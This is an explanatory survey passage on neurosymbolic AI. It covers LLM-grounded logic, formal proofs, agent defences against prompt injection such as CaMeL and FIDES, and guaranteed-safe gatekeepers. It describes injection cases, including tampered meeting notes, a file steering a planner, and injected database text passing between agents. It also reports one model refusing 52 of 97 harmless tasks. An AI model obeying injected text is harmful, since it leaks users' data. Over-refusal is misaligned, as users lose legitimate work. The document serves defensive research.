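A language model can supply the solver with information about the world instead of translating the problem for it. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) describes a reasoner that applies the rules of a logic and queries a language model about basic statements such as "Valium is a sedative". DeepProbLog's neural predicates serve a similar role in a logic program, but they need training for the task and return probabilities.

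The reasoner asks two separate questions, whether the model can verify the statement and whether it can refute it. This gives four possible results:

| Can verify | Can refute | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True, according to the model |
| No | Yes | False, according to the model |
| Yes | Yes | The model contradicts itself |
| No | No | The model doesn't know |

The models often contradicted themselves, both verifying and refuting about 30% of the statements in two sets of factual questions. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so Allen and colleagues use a *paraconsistent* logic, which prevents a contradiction from affecting unrelated statements.

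They prove that the reasoner remains *sound*, which means that its rules never lead from premises that hold to a conclusion that doesn't. In symbols, if Γ is a set of premises and φ a conclusion,

if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ⊨ φ

If the reasoner can derive φ from Γ, then φ holds under every assignment of truth values that makes Γ hold, including any assignment the language model might supply. The converse, *completeness*, is also proved, so the reasoner can derive every φ that follows from Γ.

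The proof assumes that the model's answers stay the same during the reasoning, so the system stores the model's first verdict on each statement and reuses it. The proof also assumes that the model receives a faithful description of the statement. The verdicts need not be true, and the theorem would still hold if the system decided each one by a coin toss and stored the result. Allen and colleagues state that their theorems do not cover the quality of the judgements.

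They measured that quality separately. The larger models' score on one test rose from 0.657 to 0.736 out of 1 when the system asked both questions and answered only if the results agreed. But it then answered only 58% of the questions, and many of those answers were still wrong.

A demonstration with medicines shows how the logic and the model can correct each other. Some of its rules were deliberately false, such as "benzodiazepines are not addictive". The reasoner validly derived from this rule that Valium is not addictive, and GPT-4o refuted that conclusion. Across 712 derived statements, the system flagged 92 such conflicts and continued reasoning about the rest. This works only for subjects the model knows, so it can judge a claim about Valium but not one about "compound7".

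An auditor of this design has to check doubtful verdicts about the world against evidence, whereas in LINC the doubtful messages are formulas, which a person can compare with the original text.

### Mathematics with and without formal proofs

Mathematics is a good test of whether formal proof is worth the effort, because the problems are hard and the standard of correctness is clear. Lean, a programming language with a proof checker, lets people write a theorem and its proof as code. Readers who trust Lean don't have to follow the proof, but they still have to read the theorem to check that it is the one they want proved.

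DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean. A neural network suggests steps, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and successful proofs become training material. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, the level of a silver medal.

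People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, so the result tested proof search but not formalisation. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants work in two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limits. Human graders had to check the proofs. These results show that a system can reach this level without producing formal proofs, although the comparison isn't controlled, since the problems and the underlying models were different.

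Human grading is practical for six problems, but in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model alongside *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. At a week per manuscript, checking them all would take one expert about 14 years. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that the results without them may contain errors.

For the manuscripts with Lean proofs, most of the checking is automatic, but someone still has to compare the theorem in Lean, including the definitions it uses, with the claim in the manuscript. If a definition is too narrow, Lean may confirm a much weaker result than the one stated in the manuscript. This is the same mistake as the one about the keys, but here only a specialist might notice it.

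### More capable, or only easier to trust?

The strongest evidence that a solver or proof checker makes a language model more capable comes from long, mechanical deductions and from weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 on ProofWriter. Logic-LM beat step-by-step reasoning in words by an average of 18.4% across five benchmarks, and its advantage grew with the number of reasoning steps. AlphaProof suggests that a proof checker can also be useful in training, because it can mark millions of attempts without human help.

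The advantage of using a solver or proof checker shrinks or disappears with stronger models and more naturally worded problems, as it did for GPT-4 on FOLIO and for the olympiad models of 2025. On ProofWriter, FOL-Proof made the answers more reliable but left many questions unanswered.

Published comparisons provide little evidence about the reasoning models of 2026. Olausson and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used GPT-4, and Clark and Katz used small models. Li and colleagues included DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, but as a translator for the solvers, so their accuracy measure doesn't reflect how well it would have done alone. ProofWriter's five-step problems may be easy for current models, in which case most of the 26-point gain from 2023 would disappear. A fair test would give the same current model reworded problems with and without a solver, and count wrong answers separately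 from missing ones.

Another option is to train the language model to write out the solver's steps itself. *Language Models can be Logical Solvers* (2023) introduces LoGiPT, a model trained on records of real solvers' reasoning. Its steps look like a solver's, but no solver ensures that they are valid, so a reader would have to check each one.

On this evidence, when the model is strong and the problem is in ordinary language, the formal part now mainly adds assurance. That assurance is high for mathematics, where a theorem can be short and its terms already have exact definitions, but lower for a contract or a medical guideline, where much of the difficulty is deciding what the sentences mean. Proofs about the effects of an AI agent's actions, covered in a later section, also need a formal description of the world.

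## Agents that keep untrusted data away from the planner

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read email, fetch files or pay bills. A wrong tool call can do more harm than a wrong formula in a solver, for example by sending a private file to a stranger. In a *prompt injection*, the agent follows instructions contained in text it was only supposed to read, such as an email or a web page. This can happen because a language model receives the user's request and everything it reads as one stream of text.

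Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model obey one part of its input and ignore instructions in another. He also thinks filters are a poor defence, because an attacker can keep trying until something gets past a filter that works 99% of the time. The designs in this section instead restrict where untrusted text can go, whatever it contains.

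### Labels on data

In computer security, *information-flow control* means labeling data and enforcing rules about where data with each label may go. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces the idea to Denning's work in 1976. The labels usually record *integrity* (whether the data come from a trusted source) and *confidentiality* (who may read them).

When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label. Text that is partly untrusted is untrusted. In an example from Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, users A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another. Only B and C may read a text that draws on both:

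{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules for tool calls:

- An agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced the call.
- An agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read them. If R is the set of recipients and S the set of permitted readers, then R ⊆ S.

These labels restrict where a message can go and what it can influence. Unlike a concept bottleneck, which limits what a message can be about, they don't limit its content or length.

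### CaMeL, one request at a time

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an agent into two language models. A *privileged* model plans and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A *quarantined* model with no tools processes that text instead.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues found a gap in this proposal, which they describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the notes from that meeting contain both the document's name and Bob's email address. The quarantined model has to find the address. If someone has tampered with the notes, it may return the wrong one, and the agent will send the document there. Google DeepMind's system CaMeL, which the paper introduces, closes the gap with labels. It handles a request in four steps:

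1. The privileged model sees the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. Whenever the program needs a fact from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model, which has to answer in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it runs a *policy*, a short function that people have written, which allows or denies the call.

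For Bob's document, the program might look like this:

```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes)
file = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

Let the user be Ana, and suppose that Ana, Bob and Carla can read the notes, but only Ana and Bob can read the document, which is a budget. The interpreter then keeps these labels:

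| Value | Content | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `notes` | The meeting notes | Notes file (untrusted) | Ana, Bob, Carla |
| `name` | "Budget" | Notes file (untrusted) | Ana, Bob, Carla |
| `address` | Bob's address | Notes file (untrusted) | Ana, Bob, Carla |
| `file` | The budget | Document store, and the notes through `name` (untrusted) | Ana, Bob |

Suppose the policy for `send_email` allows the call if every recipient may read the attachment, and otherwise requires Ana's approval. Bob may read the budget, so the interpreter sends the email. If the notes contained a stranger's address, the interpreter would stop and request her approval. Nothing in the notes can add a line to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the notes.

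A stricter policy might require the address itself to come from a trusted source, but it would also block the email to Bob, since his address came from the notes. Many of the drawbacks of these designs come from choices like this one.

The split can also improve privacy. The quarantined model's task is easier, so a small model on Ana's own computer could do it. The company that runs the privileged model would then never see her notes.

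### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the standard benchmark for these designs, has 97 tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. It also includes attacks that try to divert the agent. *Operationalizing CaMeL*, by Tallam and Miller (2025), who work for a security company, cites a 67% completion rate for CaMeL. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's.

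*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) later tested CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, with its policy checks off and on, and reported less favourable results. The last column counts only the attacked runs that finished.

| Planning model | Policy checks | Tasks solved without attacks | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 66.7% | 239 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 231 of 231 |
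| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 70.8% | 378 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 357 of 357 |

With the checks off, only 5 of 622 attacks succeeded, so splitting the agent in two provided most of the protection. Garby and colleagues explain that in 97 of the 144 task-attack pairings, the attack needs a tool call or file that the task's program would never include. The policy checks stopped the remaining attacks but reduced the number of solved tasks by nearly half. With so few tasks, though, the 95% confidence interval around 37.5% extends about 27 points either way.

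Tallam and Miller estimate that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that a request involving ten emails could take more than ten seconds. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a CaMeL-based agent operating a computer used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected one.

### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

CaMeL's program can contain branches, such as "if the email proposes a meeting, add it to the calendar". But the privileged model has to write every branch before any model has read the email. CaMeL can't handle a request like "do the tasks on my to-do list", because the list might call for any tool in any order.

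Costa and colleagues sorted all 97 AgentDojo tasks by how much the plan depends on the data:

| Setting | Only moves data around | A model must read the data, but the plan stays the same | Plan depends on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 19 | 19 | 2 |
| Travel | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| Banking | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Slack | 4 | 8 | 9 |

Sixteen of the 20 tasks in the last column are in banking and Slack, so the 37.5% result on banking probably overstates the performance loss for office work.

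*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) found that most failures on harmless tasks came from fixing the plan too early. An ordinary agent can add a step after an unexpected result, but a CaMeL agent has already fixed its plan. It also has to know the format of each tool's output in advance, so the researchers had to add this information to the tool descriptions.

A privileged model can sometimes get around the restriction, but doing so defeats the restriction's purpose. In one banking task, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions. In two of Garby and colleagues' runs without policy checks, the model wrote a program that had a branch for each tool and chose among them based on the file's contents, so the file controlled the agent even though the model had not seen it.

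These losses are partly deliberate. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) quotes a paper in which 11 researchers present several such designs and state that the designs are meant to stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

### Microsoft's FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, plans one step at a time, so it can react to results. Its planner receives the trusted parts of each result and a variable name, such as `#read_emails_0`, in place of each untrusted part. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, query a quarantined model about it, or open it. Opening the variable makes the planner's whole conversation untrusted, and the policy then blocks consequential actions.

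FIDES also offers a compromise for plans that depend on the data. The planner can query the quarantined model about, for example, whether the emails contain a meeting request, and receive only "yes" or "no". This answer carries at most 1 bit, and a choice from a short list of actions carries little more. A policy can allow the planner to act on such answers because they leave little room for an instruction. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need it.

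The table compares FIDES with an ordinary agent, both using GPT-4o, each with and without policy checks. The percentages are the share of tasks completed when there were no attacks, and the last column excludes attacks that the benchmark wrongly counted as successful.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
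| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Policy checks cut the ordinary agent's average success rate across the four settings from 84% to 42%, while FIDES with checks averaged 50%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models are now old, and a current planner might handle the variables better.

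The zeros in the last column come from tests in which Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A real company has to choose the labels without knowing where attacks will come from, so the result shows only that enforcement works when the labels are right.

In the computer-use test, a FIDES-based agent also used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected one, because the planner received the full history again at every step.

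### Checking the program before it runs

CaMeL applies its policies to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule such as "every incident ticket must eventually be resolved or escalated". They may also block a program only at its last line, after the agent has already run all the earlier steps.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the program before it runs. Their software turns it into a finite-state machine, in which each state is a point in the program and each transition is a possible next step. A *model checker* then tests every path against rules in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. In an example about computer security, two of the rules are:

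- always (isolating a computer → someone has already requested approval)
- always (opening a ticket → eventually resolving or escalating it)

If some path breaks a rule, the model checker returns that path, and the privileged model tries to repair the program.

Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies in this form. The other six depend on facts available only when the program runs, such as who can currently read a shared file, so CaMeL still has to check those. Both systems failed on 22 of the 97 tasks because the program did not do what the user wanted. They agreed on whether to allow the program in 59 of the other 75.

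CaMeLoT also caught all seven faulty plans in a simulated security centre, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. This is unsurprising because the researchers chose rules that CaMeL was not built to express. CaMeLoT can block safe programs because it treats any value of uncertain origin as untrusted and assumes that a loop may run any number of times.

A language model can also translate the user's request into rules, which raises the problem of formalisation again. In one system, the model chooses from ten forms of requirement, and ordinary code writes the formula. All 182 formulas produced this way were valid, whereas 419 of the 655 that GPT-4.1 nano wrote directly used names that didn't exist. But with the first method, the required actions exactly matched the correct ones for only 85 of the 97 tasks.

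### Several agents working together

Peters-Gill and colleagues asked whether a group of agents is safe if each one runs CaMeL. In their system, a coordinating agent gets information about job applicants from a database agent, summarises it, and tells a notification agent to send the summary to Julie on Slack. The coordinator's program put the summary inside its instruction to the notification agent, whose privileged model treated the whole instruction as a trusted request, so text from the database reached a planner. When the database contained an injected instruction, the notification agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

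Each agent had followed its own rules, but the label disappeared when the text passed from one agent to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if at least one tool returns untrusted data and the agents can freely use results from one call in the next.

*Multi-CaMeL* gives each call between agents two channels. One carries the instruction, which the interpreter rejects if any part of it depends on a tool's output. The other carries values that keep their labels and that the receiving planner can't read.

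They tested five models on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, using 949 attacked tasks per model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, they measured how many percentage points of task success each step cost:

| | Average of five models | Two strongest models |
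|---|---|---|
| Adding CaMeL to each agent | 21.6 | 13.4 |
| Moving from separate CaMeL to multi-CaMeL | 3.2 | 0.85 |

These tests used no data policies, so the losses come from planning in advance and from the limits on communication. Policies like those in the banking test could add to the losses.

The security benefit on this benchmark also depends on the model. Without protection, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 but none against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is safe, since stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model in a large public competition. Relying on a model's own caution can also make it less useful. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

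### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL and FIDES control where data goes and what can influence a tool call, but they don't ensure that either model's judgement is right. If the meeting notes name the wrong document and Bob is allowed to read it, CaMeL will send it to him. The quarantined model may also misread the notes or write a misleading summary, and the privileged model may misunderstand Ana's request.

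Garby and colleagues built an agent that shows where this limit lies. It runs in their programming language, LLMbda, and they used the proof checker Lean to verify a property called *noninterference*. If a program has no *endorsements*, which are explicit exceptions for untrusted values, changing its untrusted inputs can't change how likely each trusted result is, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The planner writes any endorsements into the program before the agent reads any real data.

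With GPT-5.2, this agent solved 75% of the banking tasks with its checks on, twice CaMeL's rate, although it enforced only a subset of CaMeL's policies. Across three models, it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to make the payment described in a file whose contents an attacker has replaced. The program endorsed the file because the task required it, and a label can't show whether a bill is genuine. Without endorsements, the attack fails, but the agent also completes fewer legitimate tasks. Its success rate fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another.

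Even the guarantee about where data go depends on accurate tracking. CaMeL has no proof of this guarantee, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in its interpreter. For example, a program might mark a customer as "standard", then change the mark to "premium" if the customer's private balance is high. CaMeL labels the mark as private only if it changes. A mark that stays "standard" counts as public, although it reveals that the balance is not high. CaMeL also retries failed programs outside the part that tracks labels, so failures can reveal private information. Multi-CaMeL has the first gap too, but it doesn't retry failed programs.

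By design, FIDES does not prevent a similar kind of inference: someone who can see which tools the agent calls may learn something about the private data that influenced those calls. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing this would rule out almost any publicly visible action after the agent has read private data.

People also have to write the policies, update them and decide the doubtful cases. If Ana approves a request without looking, the stranger still gets the budget. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users may tire of such requests, and Willison worries that they will start approving everything.

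An auditor can read the program, the labels and the policies, trace why the agent sent an email, and change a policy without retraining either model. Proving that sending the email will do no harm would also require a model of the world, like those in the gatekeeper designs of the next section.

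## A gatekeeper with a world model, a specification and a proof checker

To prove that an action will do no harm, people need a formal description of what the action does to the world and a formal definition of harm. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of designs that require both. Besides the AI itself, a "guaranteed safe" system has three components:

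- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect their surroundings.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* acts as gatekeeper. It passes an output only with a guarantee that the output meets the specification, according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a *certificate*, such as a proof, that a simple program can check, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges to the correct limit as computing power grows. The last option allows guardrails like the one in the Scientist AI proposal, which Bengio coauthored.

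Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Low level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can read (1) | Causal models that experts have fully audited (3) | None, because the specification holds in every possible world (5) |
| Specification | Human judges follow their intuitions (1) | Formal logic, with neural networks recognising some concepts (4) | Everything people might want, in every context (7) |
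| Verifier | Improvised tests (1) | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever (6) | A proof short enough for people to read (10) |

They want a verifier at level 8 or above, which at least puts a number on what remains unchecked.

### A heating controller with a certificate

Suppose a large neural network designs a controller for the heating in a nursery. The specification requires the room to stay between 17 and 23°C. The world model works in steps of ten minutes. In each step, the room loses a tenth of the difference between its temperature T and the outside temperature O, and the heater adds h degrees:

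T′ = T − 0.1(T − O) + h

The heater can add at most 3 degrees per step, the outside temperature can be anything from 0 to 10°C, and the room starts between 19 and 21°C. The network proposes the rule h = 1.5 + 0.4(20 − T), which heats more when the room is colder. Putting this into the world model gives

T′ − 20 = 0.5(T − 20) + 0.1(O − 5)

So each step halves the room's distance from 20°C, and the weather then shifts the temperature by at most half a degree.

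Along with the rule, the network supplies a function, B(T) = |T − 20| − 2. Engineers call such a function a *barrier certificate*. It proves that the room never reaches a forbidden temperature if it passes three tests:

1. B is zero or less at every starting temperature. Here it is at most 1 − 2 = −1.
2. B is above zero at every forbidden temperature. Below 17°C or above 23°C, it is more than 3 − 2 = 1.
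3. If B is zero or less now, it is still zero or less after the next step, whatever the weather. A room within 2 degrees of 20°C will be within 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 = 1.5 degrees of it, so B will be at most −0.5.

The room therefore stays between 18 and 22°C. In that range the rule requires 0.7 to 2.3 degrees of heat, which the heater can supply.

If the network had proposed a constant 2.5 degrees of heat, the checker would have rejected it, because a room at 22°C could reach 23.3°C in one step. A rejection doesn't prove that a controller is dangerous, because the checker would also reject the good rule if it came with the function |T − 20| − 4, which is negative at the forbidden temperature of 23.5°C.

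When disturbances are random, a certificate can instead give an upper limit on the probability of failure. Suppose a function is never negative, is at least 1 at every forbidden temperature, and never rises on average from one step to the next. Its starting value is then an upper limit on the chance that the room ever gets too hot or too cold.

### Why the network can stay opaque

The checker receives only the rule and the function. How the network found them doesn't affect the results of the three tests, whether it used careful reasoning, got lucky or was pursuing some goal of its own. Finding a proof can be very hard, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one. People need to understand that code, but not the network or even the proof.

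The checker can also work while the system is running. Suppose the network controls the heater directly, and the checker allows an action only if the room will still be between 18 and 22°C after the next step. At 21°C, it would allow any heating from 0 to 2.1 degrees. The check takes two additions, regardless of the network's size.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an explicit world model is often easier to write than a readable version of the AI's strategy. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a method for playing well.

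The gatekeeper tests what an output would do, whereas a concept bottleneck only passes on messages, which can be false. The proof still depends on a correct temperature reading, so a thermometer next to the radiator would make it useless. The network must also have no way to act except through the gatekeeper. Dalrymple and colleagues require every output to pass the verifier, but don't specify how engineers should contain the AI.

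The checker also tests only the properties written in the specification. A controller that aimed for 21°C, with the rule h = 1.6 + 0.4(21 − T), would pass the same three tests and use more fuel. The certificate shows an auditor why the controller is allowed, but not why the network produced it. An auditor who objects to the fuel use can add a limit on it to the specification and run the check again without retraining anything.

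### When the world model is wrong

If someone opens a window, the nursery may lose 30% of the temperature difference per step instead of 10%. With 0°C outside, a room at 20°C then falls to 15.5°C in ten minutes. The proof is still valid, but it assumes the window is shut.

Critics can argue that the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, a controller with a proof meets the specification with probability at least

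(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1 in 100,000 for the nursery, the guarantee is 99.9% for a day of 144 steps but only 59% for a year. The formula is useful only if someone can justify the value of ε, which is hard for events that nobody thought to include.

A model can also list possibilities without giving them probabilities, so that the proof has to cover every one. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for human behaviour, because a model of people that was both readable and highly accurate would be an extremely advanced AI. This approach makes some proofs impossible. If the nursery's model allows for the window being open at any time, no rule can pass, because a room at 18°C would drop to 15.6°C even with the heater at full power.

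Run-time monitoring offers further protection by detecting when the model's predictions fail. From 20°C, the model predicts a temperature between 19.5 and 20.5°C after one step, so a reading of 15.5°C shows that something is wrong. The system can then switch to a simpler backup controller with stronger guarantees. In the nursery, the backup could only sound an alarm, since the heater is too weak. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off is not always safe, for example in a moving car.

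They also reply, more generally, that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage for an auditor. They also argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. But that AI's knowledge might exist only in its weights, while a gatekeeper needs a model that people can audit.

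*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area and describes the world models involved as still hard to build. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) advise engineers not to treat a symbolic world model as unquestionable truth, because errors from sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions carry over into it. They want the learned part to report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, and a verified safe controller to take over when a monitor detects danger.

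### When harm is hard to define

A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is harder to specify than a temperature limit. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm may fail once an AI optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, an AI that must keep complaints low could make it difficult to complain.

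Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with tasks that have simple specifications. Engineers already write such specifications for collision avoidance and medical devices. It also helps to define safety for the whole system, because "the car does not hit anyone" can be specified in terms of positions, while nobody can specify which pixels make up a pedestrian. The proof then needs a model of how often the camera misses people.

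They think a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens is within reach. They also describe a much harder goal, an AI that would prove, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. The synthesiser could work from a list of forbidden sequences, but the AI would need a model of how molecules cause disease.

Another option is to write the specification in logic and let a neural network decide what counts as "injured". This makes reasoning shortcuts possible again, because the network may learn the wrong meaning of "injured".

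Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the AI should do, and that AI can help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. The first reply is fair, but it only shows that the alternatives have the same problem.

### When proofs take too long

Formal proof has been slow even for ordinary software. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify.

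The proposed solution is to have AI write the proofs. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, on which general-purpose models wrote code with a valid proof for 82% of the tasks in one language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. A team later used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file returns the original.

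These results are strong evidence that proofs about software are getting easier to produce, but weaker evidence that the same is true for open settings such as a hospital or an economy. The benchmark supplied the specifications, and a program's behaviour follows from its code, so nobody had to model patients or markets. Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining proofs about small components into a proof about the whole system, but acknowledge that some AI components have no formal specification.

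### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59m into a programme to build such a gatekeeper. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), written by the programme's first director, describes a plan to demonstrate it in at least one narrow field, such as balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains or running clinical trials. Leading AI models would help experts write the world model, search for proofs and train a controller that the checker could verify.

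Dalrymple also hoped to influence international policy. In his game-theoretic sketch, cooperation becomes a rational choice for competing developers if guarded AI makes the world safe from rogue AI within 15 years and meanwhile yields more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. A successful demonstration was supposed to convince developers that both were possible.

Nine teams received funding to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA planned to give another £18m to one organisation for the machine-learning work, but stopped the selection in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected many of the necessary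 capabilities to arrive without the programme's funding.

ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for physical systems as well. ARIA explains on its *Safeguarded AI* web page that the plan had depended on the possibility that high-risk AI would not become openly available, and that rapid progress had ruled this out. A gatekeeper controls only the AI behind it, so it offers little protection if people can get an equally capable model elsewhere.

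Dalrymple became an adviser, Ammann took over as director, and in May 2026 Ammann published version 2.0 of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. The two versions differ in these ways:

| | 2024 thesis | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main product | A gatekeeper workflow for deploying AI | Open-source tools for AI-written models and proofs |
| The £18m | Machine-learning work at one secure organisation | More work on the tools |
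| International agreement on gatekeepers | A central hope | Less likely to come in time |
| First application | A physical system, such as a power grid | Cybersecurity |

The tools would also support *neural certificates*, which serve the same purpose as the function B when a system is too complicated for anyone to write B by hand. Training finds the certificate, and a small trusted checker tests it.

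Cybersecurity suits formal proof because the world model consists mostly of code and hardware. In a 2012–2017 programme, the US defence research agency DARPA built verified flight software, including for a helicopter, that expert attackers could not break. But proofs about code don't stop phishing or a supplier's compromised update. In its May 2026 call for proposals, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA estimates that 30–40% of cyberattack costs don't depend on such methods.

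The call offered £20m, and ARIA has since backed eight projects with £22m. Their goals include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call describes eight-week cycles in which teams build and verify a component for six weeks, a separate team attacks it for one, and the last week is for review.

ARIA's programme page gives no results from the eight projects, but it reports progress from an earlier team working on medicine supply chains. That team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test systems. None of this work yet shows a gatekeeper running a physical system, so the central claim of the 2024 thesis remains untested.

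### What people still have to audit

Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people have to understand and audit these carefully. In the zlib result, for example, a program that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy the property that decompression restores the original, yet it would compress nothing. A proof checker can't detect that a specification omits something people wanted.

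In cybersecurity, ARIA's call lists three things that can be wrong even if every proof is correct. The specification may be incomplete, the list of possible attacks may omit one, and the underlying hardware or software may not behave as assumed. For example, if a team proves that a firewall forwards messages only from approved addresses, an attacker can still get through by forging an approved address, and the proof remains correct. ARIA therefore pays people to attack the verified components.

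Ammann wants tools that show auditors unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. An auditor of the nursery might see a simulated cold day with the window open. Ammann also wants fair procedures for deciding how much risk is acceptable, since a proof can't settle whether 17°C is warm enough for a baby. Another organisation that relies on the proof must be able to confirm that the proof applies to the system in use.

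People may need to do more auditing as AI does more of the drafting. Both versions of the programme expect AI to draft world models and specifications as well as proofs. A small proof checker catches bad proofs, whoever wrote them, but no comparable tool exists for bad specifications. If the AI that drafts a specification is unreliable or has goals of its own, the only protection is a person who reads the draft and notices what is missing. Ammann says it is an open question how far the programme's approach depends on AI systems remaining reliable and steerable.

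## Whether built-in structure costs capability

A gatekeeper limits what an AI may do, but the AI behind it can be any neural network. Most of the other designs put the structured part inside the system, where it also affects how well the system performs. Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) at Tufts University measured this effect in *The Price Is Not Right* by comparing a hybrid robot controller with end-to-end models on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

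### What each system received

The robot was a simulated arm that moved blocks between three platforms instead of the usual disks between pegs. It had to rebuild a tower on another platform, moving one block at a time and never putting a larger block on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n blocks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three blocks and 15 for four.

The end-to-end models were two versions of π0, a *vision-language-action model* (VLA) from Physical Intelligence. A VLA is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words, and outputs movements. One version had to plan the moves itself, while the other received a correct plan one command at a time.

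In the hybrid, a neural network estimates the positions of the blocks from the same two cameras. A symbolic planner then searches for a sequence of legal moves, and small neural networks carry out each move. These small networks receive only the positions, relative to the gripper, of the blocks involved in the current move.

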